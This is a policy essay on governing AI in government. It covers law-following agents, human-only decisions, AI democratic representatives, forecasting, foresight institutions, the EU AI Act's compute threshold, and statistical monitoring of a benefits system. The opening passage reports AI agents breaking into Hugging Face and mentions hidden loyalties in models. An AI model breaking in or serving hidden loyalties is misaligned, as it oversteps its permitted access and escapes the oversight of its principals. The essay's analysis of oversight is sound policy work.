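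Progress on getting AI agents to follow the law has been modest so far. Kolt's laboratory has tests for offences such as insider trading and copyright violations, and reports that telling an agent to comply sometimes helps. But Kolt also examined the January 2026 version of Anthropic's "constitution", the document that guides Claude's behaviour, and its absolute limits didn't include obeying the law. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face this summer, so at least some recent models don't reliably stay within the law.

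Even a perfectly obedient model would run into gaps in the law. One is the problem of intent, which the draft CLAIM Act also raises. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, describes another gap, in which some acts are harmless when one person does them but harmful when millions of agents do. For example, certain trades can together distort a market.

The harder problem is who decides what the law requires. A South Korean soldier that night had an order from the president, under a decree that claimed the force of law. A law-following AI in his place would have had to decide, within minutes, whether the decree was valid. Each possible authority has a weakness:

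- If the president's lawyers decide, the model will obey the person it is supposed to restrain.
- If the developer decides, a private company gets a veto over the government. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how badly a government may take even open limits on what it can do with a model.
- If the model decides for itself, nobody can vote it out or appeal against it. Every copy would also probably reach the same conclusion, so instead of 200 separate chances of a refusal there would be one.
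- If the courts decide, the answer is legitimate but may come weeks too late.

Courts are still the best choice for deciding whether an order is lawful, provided that the AI system does nothing irreversible while it waits for a ruling. The system could refuse orders that existing rulings clearly forbid, carry out those that are clearly lawful, and ask a court about the rest. This would sometimes delay a lawful order in a real emergency, so legislators would need to keep a judge on call and specify in advance which actions can't wait. Asking a court would not help against a ruler who had already replaced the judges or changed the law, and a law-following AI would then enforce the new rules more thoroughly than human officials could.

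A government could partly test whether an AI system follows the law by running surprise drills. Outsiders, ideally chosen by parliament rather than the president, would send the system realistic illegal orders, such as one to delete some of the votes, mixed with unusual but lawful ones. If the system refused nearly all the illegal orders and few of the lawful ones, that would count in favour of law-following AI. A hidden loyalty found in a widely used model would count heavily against relying on such AI, as would a contract that required a police system to obey the president without legal limits.

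### Which decisions should stay with people?

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a person, not an AI, should make any decision that determines fundamental rights, uses coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or needs moral judgement that nobody can write down in advance. They call these decisions the "non-delegable core". However accurate the AI is, somebody must be answerable for such a decision, and the public can't punish a model or remove it from office as it can an official. Having a second AI check the first doesn't help, because there is still no person responsible for the decision.

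They add that better AI makes this harder to maintain. An official who has seen the software outperform her for a year will find it hard to overrule, and her manager will question whether she is needed.

If an AI wrongly stops fewer benefits than officials do, the principle that officials must decide harms the people the AI would have spared. Letting an official approve the AI's decisions might avoid most of that harm, but she could easily become the rubber stamp that Ben Green warns about. For benefits, a named official who can halt the system and a quick appeal to a person would probably protect claimants better than requiring an official to sign every file. The case for requiring an official is much stronger for arrests, detention and the use of force. An official who can refuse is valuable there even if she is less accurate than the software, because she may stop an abuse of power that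 the software was built to carry out.

### Could AI make democracy work better?

More capable AI could also help citizens. Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that AI and the law should both expand what people are able to do. Taking part in government is a good place to start because it takes so much time. A shop owner who wants to object to a new parking rule has to find the draft, understand it, work out which clause affects her and write to the council before the deadline. She will probably leave this to the trade association if it takes ten hours, but she may do it herself if a model reduces the work to half an hour.

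Someone still has to read a letter that took half an hour to write with AI, just as someone has to read AI-written responses to consultations. People can already get this kind of help, with mixed results. They use it to write planning objections in Britain, and in American courts it has led to filings with invented citations. A rise in the number of submissions would therefore prove little. A council should check whether they come from people who rarely took part before, such as tenants and shift workers, and whether any of them changed the final text. If the same organisations still win every change, making it easier to take part has mostly increased the number of documents.

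*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI should speed up democratic processes too. In its example, a company plans a project that will displace many people, and the company's AI obtains the permits before those people can organise. An AI representative would immediately negotiate limits on the project, based on what its constituents value, and give reasons that anyone can inspect.

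Such a representative would need more than old opinion polls, since people change their minds when circumstances change. Edelman and colleagues suggest a method developed by Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a chatbot interviews people about a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot asks what they would pay attention to, and people tend to move from slogans to specific considerations, such as whether she can talk to a mentor she trusts. Participants then judge whether a person who moves from one value to another in that situation has become wiser. Software combines these judgements into a "moral graph" and identifies the values that participants consider wisest.

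In a representative sample of Americans, 89% said the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is encouraging, but they had little to lose, and people may be less generous when the result is a motorway through their street. Edelman and colleagues describe the broader approach as "still mostly theoretical".

A city could test an AI representative without giving it any power. For a year, the AI would record how it would vote on each planning decision. After each council vote, a random group of residents would hear both sides and decide for themselves. The results would support the idea if the AI agreed with the residents more often than elected councillors did. The city should also check separately how often the AI agrees with the people most affected by each decision, because an AI that agrees with 90% of residents could still disagree with every family that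 has to move.

An accurate AI still wouldn't have a mandate. Voters can remove a councillor who betrays them, but they can't easily tell whether a company has adjusted their AI representative. If a city lets AI negotiate for its residents because companies move too fast for the council, it has given in to the competitive pressure that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

A safer version would let the AI delay decisions but not make them. If a permit seemed to conflict with what residents had said they valued, the AI could suspend it for 30 days and explain why, and the elected council would then vote. The suspension would give residents time to organise before work began, though a mistaken objection would delay the company by a month.

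## What would foresight require?

How soon governments will face such choices depends on how fast AI improves, and even specialists have often misjudged this.

### How good are the forecasts?

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts to predict the best model's score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

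The experts' forecast was less wrong than it seems. The problems change over time, so later models may score lower on newer sets. According to a reader's comment under the article, the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five where the experts expected about two. A score of 33% on so few problems is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%.

In 2022, the institute began a bigger test, a tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at prediction). According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But participants were too optimistic about green technology. The experts' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in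 2024 was 60 times the actual amount. A minister therefore can't correct expert forecasts just by assuming that everything will arrive sooner than predicted. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that continued the current trend.

Even within AI, forecasting errors vary with what is being forecast. In a survey about 2025, the median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern about AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. A forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence also greatly underestimated revenue, but was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks. Revenue is a rough indicator of how much people use AI, so underestimating it may be the more important error for governments.

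Forecasts of more general AI have changed a great deal. Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part, has a question titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, meaning a single system that can manage a set of tasks a typical college graduate could do. The news site The Decoder once reported that the median answer had moved from 2050 to October 2042 and then to January 2026, which has now passed. In December 2024, the median was December 2026. Ten months later, it was October 2027, still two years away. By October 2026, it had moved slightly earlier, to September 2027, and the date for a more demanding kind of general AI had moved from June 2033 to November 2030. Metaculus gave only a 50% chance that this second date would fall between March 2028 and October 2036.

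A government can ask how each policy would turn out at several speeds of AI progress. If its plans instead depend on predicting the date when AI will reach a given capability, it will probably get that date wrong.

| Policy | Progress stalls | Current pace continues | Progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log every input, output and model version | Helps find past errors | Helps find past errors | Helps find past errors, including those from models already replaced |
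| Dismiss caseworkers now because next year's model will be better | Claims pile up | Works only if the model is also reliable | Nobody can take over when the model fails |
| Write a fixed list of model tests into a statute | Stays usable | Goes out of date within a few years | Goes out of date before it takes effect |

Logging imposes some burden however fast AI develops, but it is never a serious mistake. The other two policies depend on a forecast being right. A government may still want to adopt one of them, provided it can reverse the decision, as Collingridge advised.

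### Scanning and scenarios

Horizon scanning means regularly looking for early signs of change, for instance in research papers, new products and complaints, and telling decision-makers which signs matter. Scenario planning starts from uncertainties that would change a decision. A benefits office might imagine that models become much cheaper but no more reliable, or that its only supplier leaves the market, and then check whether its plans would still work.

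Scanning often fails because nobody has to act on the results. A team can correctly warn that AI will flood consultations with fake letters, but the warning achieves nothing if the official who designs consultations never reads it. Scenarios tend to fail when managers pick the most comfortable one and treat it as the plan. The time frame can also be wrong. Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 2* describes technology foresight as looking 10 to 30 years ahead. That suits decisions about universities or power stations, but an office signing a three-year software contract needs to know what might change before the contract ends.

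AI is making forecasts cheaper. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. The writer works with a company that sells AI forecasting, but he admits that the agents are sometimes overconfident and misapply probability. If the agents are good enough, even a small agency could update its forecasts every week, but it would still need somebody to decide what to do when a forecast changes.

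### Foresight bodies in parliament

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to explain new technologies to legislators. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it. Its reports set out options and usually left the choice to Congress.

One of those reports, from 1986, examined how agencies compared computer records to find people who might be receiving benefits wrongly. Two years later, Congress passed a law that generally requires agencies to verify a match independently, notify the person and let her contest it before cutting her benefit. The report wasn't the only reason for the law, but it shows how useful this work can be. OTA had examined the underlying problem three decades before Robodebt, which badly needed a similar duty to verify matches.

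In 1995, a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Critics said that other bodies could do the same work and that its reports often came too late. The Government Accountability Office now assesses technologies for Congress, so some of the capacity has returned. OTA had bipartisan oversight, but legislators still saw it as an easy saving. Foresight is easy to cut because its benefits come later and are hard to prove.

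Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, and it became permanent in 2000. Once in each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee responds. The committee's 17 members are legislators who also sit in their party groups, so they can share what they learn directly with colleagues who vote on bills. In 2021, the committee held a hearing with the language model GPT-3, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

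The committee's weakness is that it normally doesn't handle legislation. It can recommend that another committee rewrite a bill, but it can't require it. A parliament could strengthen such a body by requiring the responsible minister to answer its warnings in writing within, say, 60 days. The minister could still reject a warning, but couldn't later claim not to have received it.

### Sandboxes and pilots

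In a regulatory sandbox, companies test a product for a limited time under supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. The regulator sees how the product works before it has millions of users, and the company learns what the regulator will expect. Under the EU AI Act, a participant that follows the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines for breaking the Act, but still has to pay for any damage it causes.

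Sandboxes miss problems that arise only at scale, such as thousands of people using the same tool to object to a planning application. Joining is also voluntary, so a company with something to hide is unlikely to apply, and companies that do join may advertise their participation as if it were official approval. Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that the deadline for EU member states to set up their sandboxes has moved from August 2026 to August 2027. The main high-risk duties begin only four months later, which leaves little time to learn from the sandboxes.

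Margan distinguishes sandboxes from regulatory pilots, in which the regulator tests a rule of its own. For example, a ministry could require benefits offices in half of its districts, chosen at random, to explain every refusal in plain language. If those offices correct more mistakes than the others without much extra delay, the ministry can extend the rule to the rest. The regulator needs to choose the measure of success before the pilot starts, because supporters could otherwise pick one afterwards that makes the rule look successful.

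### Soft law

Soft law consists of guidelines, codes of conduct, private standards and other rules that courts can't directly enforce. Gary Marchant, who described the pacing problem, defends soft law in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021). His main argument is that legislation may never arrive. Some people had insisted 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but by 2021 the United States still had no binding law specific to it.

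But Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez also found that about two-thirds of 634 soft law programmes for AI had no public mechanism to ensure compliance. The successful programmes tended to have legitimacy and some indirect form of enforcement. Leading journals, for instance, publish stem-cell research only if the scientists show that they followed agreed standards, even though the law doesn't require them to.

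Governments can also enforce standards this way because they buy so much software. If an agency buys only from vendors who meet a logging standard, the standard becomes close to compulsory for vendors who want its business. Insurers can do the same by refusing to cover companies that ignore a code. Without such pressure, soft law works best when companies gain from following it, for example because their products then work together. Marchant acknowledges that it is harder to get a company to give up a profitable way of manipulating its users. A weak code can also delay a proper law, because legislators may believe companies are already dealing with the problem.

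### Laws that expire

A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, while a review clause only requires somebody to examine the law. Both are useful when legislators expect to learn a lot in the next few years. But reviews often end in a report that nobody acts on, and legislators may renew an expiring law at the last minute without reading the evidence.

A sunset clause also changes who benefits from deadlock. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it, so the ban's opponents never had to win a vote to repeal it. If Congress imposed a safety duty on AI developers that expired after five years, companies that opposed it would only have to block its renewal, which is far easier than passing a repeal.

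For this reason, legislators should generally set the permission to use AI to expire and make the protection permanent. A parliament could let a welfare ministry automate refusals for three years. To continue, the ministry would have to show how often the system had been wrong and how quickly officials had corrected its mistakes. If parliament deadlocked over renewal, officials would go back to deciding refusals themselves, and claimants would keep their right to appeal.

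A sunrise clause brings a law into effect when a condition is met. The European Commission originally proposed to link the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties to the availability of technical standards and other support, with final dates in case these never came. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Waiting for standards avoids imposing duties that nobody knows how to meet, but it also gives companies that help write the standards a reason to delay them.

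### Powers to update a law

Legislators can also let an executive body change the details. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list. Parliament or the member states then normally have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. This is much faster than amending the Act.

The power is deliberately narrow. The Commission can add uses only in areas that the Act already names, and only if they are at least as risky as uses on the list. It could arguably add software that drafts laws, because "democratic processes" is one of the named areas. Adding a dangerous use in any other area would require amending the Act itself. Article 112 requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list and the prohibitions need changes, but does not require it to make any.

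These limits are well justified. EU law lets the Commission change only non-essential parts of legislation because voters can't remove its officials the way they can remove a member of parliament. The power to change legislation can also weaken protection. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) reports that this year's amendments require the Commission to identify, by August 2027, where other EU product laws protect people well enough to limit the AI Act's duties. Whether an update helps the public depends partly on who examines it during those three months.

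### How the compute threshold ages

The Act's threshold of 10^25 training calculations for general-purpose models with systemic risk shows how a number in a law becomes outdated when nobody updates it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 calculations and that training xAI's Grok-3, released two years later, took about 4.6 × 10^26. The threshold was thus about half of GPT-4's total and about one forty-sixth of Grok-3's.

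*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the growth of frontier training compute at about one doubling every six months. To keep its place relative to the largest models, the threshold would have to follow

threshold after t months = 10^25 × 2^(t/6)

If the EU AI Act's training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations had doubled every six months, it would have risen 64-fold, to 6.4 × 10^26, in the three years since legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023. The proposal to raise it to 10^26 would have covered only the first 20 months of that increase.

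Only a handful of models were above the threshold when legislators chose it. Epoch AI's list, which ends around mid-2025, includes 33 models above it and 22 more that might be. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the median forecast is 81. A supervisor with a fixed number of staff would have less time for each model as the count grew.

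Raising the number isn't obviously right, though. A model that could help someone attack a power grid doesn't become safer because a rival releases a bigger one. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with fewer calculations. If these methods halved the amount needed every year (a made-up rate), a model trained with 1.25 × 10^24 calculations in late 2026 would be as capable as one that took 10^25 three years earlier. A threshold meant to catch the few most advanced models should rise over time, while one meant to catch models above a fixed level of danger should fall. Legislators have to decide which they want before anyone can update the number sensibly.

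Developers can also stay below the threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model and letting a model do more computing when it answers a question. The Act's threshold doesn't count computing done at that stage.

The Commission can deal with much of this by changing the threshold through a delegated act or by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold and it had not committed to doing so. The power to update the threshold doesn't help much if the Commission can put off using it indefinitely.

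### From a power to a trigger

A trigger is a preset condition that, once met, requires an institution to act. For example, once 50 models exceed the AI Act's threshold, the Act could give the Commission 90 days to change the threshold or publish its reasons for keeping it. The Commission would still make the decision, but it could not leave the threshold unchanged without explaining why.

The condition has to be one that people can still measure when it matters. Suppose that in January 2026 legislators had required stricter tests for any model with a METR time horizon above 40 hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so nobody could have said with confidence whether a model exceeded 40. Triggers based on harm, such as people's benefits being wrongly stopped, tend to last longer because the harm is the same whichever model caused it.

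### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benefits office makes 100,000 automated decisions a month and accepts an error rate of 2%. Every month, officials pick 1,000 decisions at random and check them from scratch. They expect 20 errors and pause the system if they find 30 or more.

Even if the software hasn't changed, the number of errors in the sample will vary by chance. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding exactly k errors is

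P(k) = C(1000, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(1000 − k)

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions out of 1,000. Adding up P(k) for every k from 30 upwards gives the chance of a pause.

| True error rate | Expected errors | Chance of a pause that month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | About 2% |
| 3% | 30 | About 53% |
| 4% | 40 | About 96% |

The office would get a false alarm in 2% of months, or about one every four years. If the error rate doubles, the office will almost certainly notice within a month. A rise to 3% is harder to spot, but the office has an 89% chance of catching it within three months.

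The office could react faster by pausing at 25 errors. It would then catch a rise to 3% in a single month about 85% of the time, but it would have almost two false alarms a year. The right threshold depends on how much harm a pause does compared with another month of errors, so the people who bear that harm should have a say in setting it.

### What the check misses

The overall error rate can hide a large rise in errors for a small group. Suppose 1% of the decisions concern people with two employers, and an update raises the error rate for them from 2% to 50%. The office now makes 500 wrong decisions a month about these people, but the overall error rate rises only to about 2.5%. The chance of a pause is about 17% a month, so on average the pause would come after about six months. By then the office would have made about 3,000 wrong decisions about these people.

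Checking an extra 100 decisions about people with two jobs would reveal the problem immediately, because officials would find about 50 errors where they expected two. But somebody has to think of that group first. The office can't check every group it can imagine, because with 50 checks, each with a 2% false alarm rate, at least one would raise a false alarm in 64% of months. It is better to check a few groups that the software is likely to misjudge and to look for patterns in complaints. In the Dutch scandal, a daycare centre and a childminding agency noticed a pattern that individual parents couldn't see.

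The check also depends on the reviewers' accuracy. If they recognise only 80% of errors, a true error rate of 4% looks like 3.2%, and the chance of a pause within a month drops from 96% to about two in three. Planting known errors among the cases can reveal how many the reviewers miss. The problem is worse if the reviewers follow the same wrong rule as the software. An official who believed that income averaging was lawful would have marked most of Robodebt's false debts as correct, so the check would never have triggered a pause.

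An error count also gives a €5 mistake the same weight as the loss of a family's whole income, so the office may want a separate, lower limit for serious errors. Finally, after a pause, the office still has to work out whom to repay. At a 4% error rate, the software gets 4,000 decisions wrong in a month, and the sample contains only about 40 of them, so officials have to find the others from the logs.

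### What an institution needs first

The office needs to measure how often its caseworkers are wrong before it sets the trigger. Otherwise, it has no sound basis for accepting a 2% error rate, and a manager under pressure can argue that 30 errors are normal.

Measuring takes staff time: at 12 minutes per decision, 1,000 checks a month take 200 hours, slightly more than one full-time official can work. If budget cuts reduced the sample to 100, the office would have to pause at six errors to keep false alarms about as rare as with 1,000 checks, and it would catch a doubling of the error rate in only 21% of months. Staff must also understand what they are checking. Engin and colleagues warn that a regulator can demand transparency and still be unable to tell whether a system is transparent.

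Someone must also have the authority to stop the system. A manager whose budget depends on the savings shouldn't have it, because she will be tempted to order another study first. It would be safer to pause the system automatically at 30 errors and let a senior official restart it only after publishing the cause and the correction. Without publication, outsiders may not learn whether anyone complied, as happened with the American deadline for high-impact systems.

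Even a manager with full authority will hesitate to pause the software if that means nobody gets paid. At 37 cases a day and 20 working days a month, one official can decide 740 cases, so the office would need about 135 officials to make all 100,000 monthly decisions without the software. Few governments would keep that many in reserve. But if 10,000 of those decisions are refusals or cuts, 14 officials could take them over while the software kept approving claims and existing payments continued unchanged. The state would overpay some people during the pause, and the law should specify in advance whether the state can ask for the money back.

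Those 14 officials need regular practice, since people who haven't decided a case for two years will be slow and make mistakes. The office could give them a share of ordinary cases every week and switch off the software's refusals for a day twice a year. It would then find problems in a quiet month, such as old case files that nobody can open without the vendor's program.
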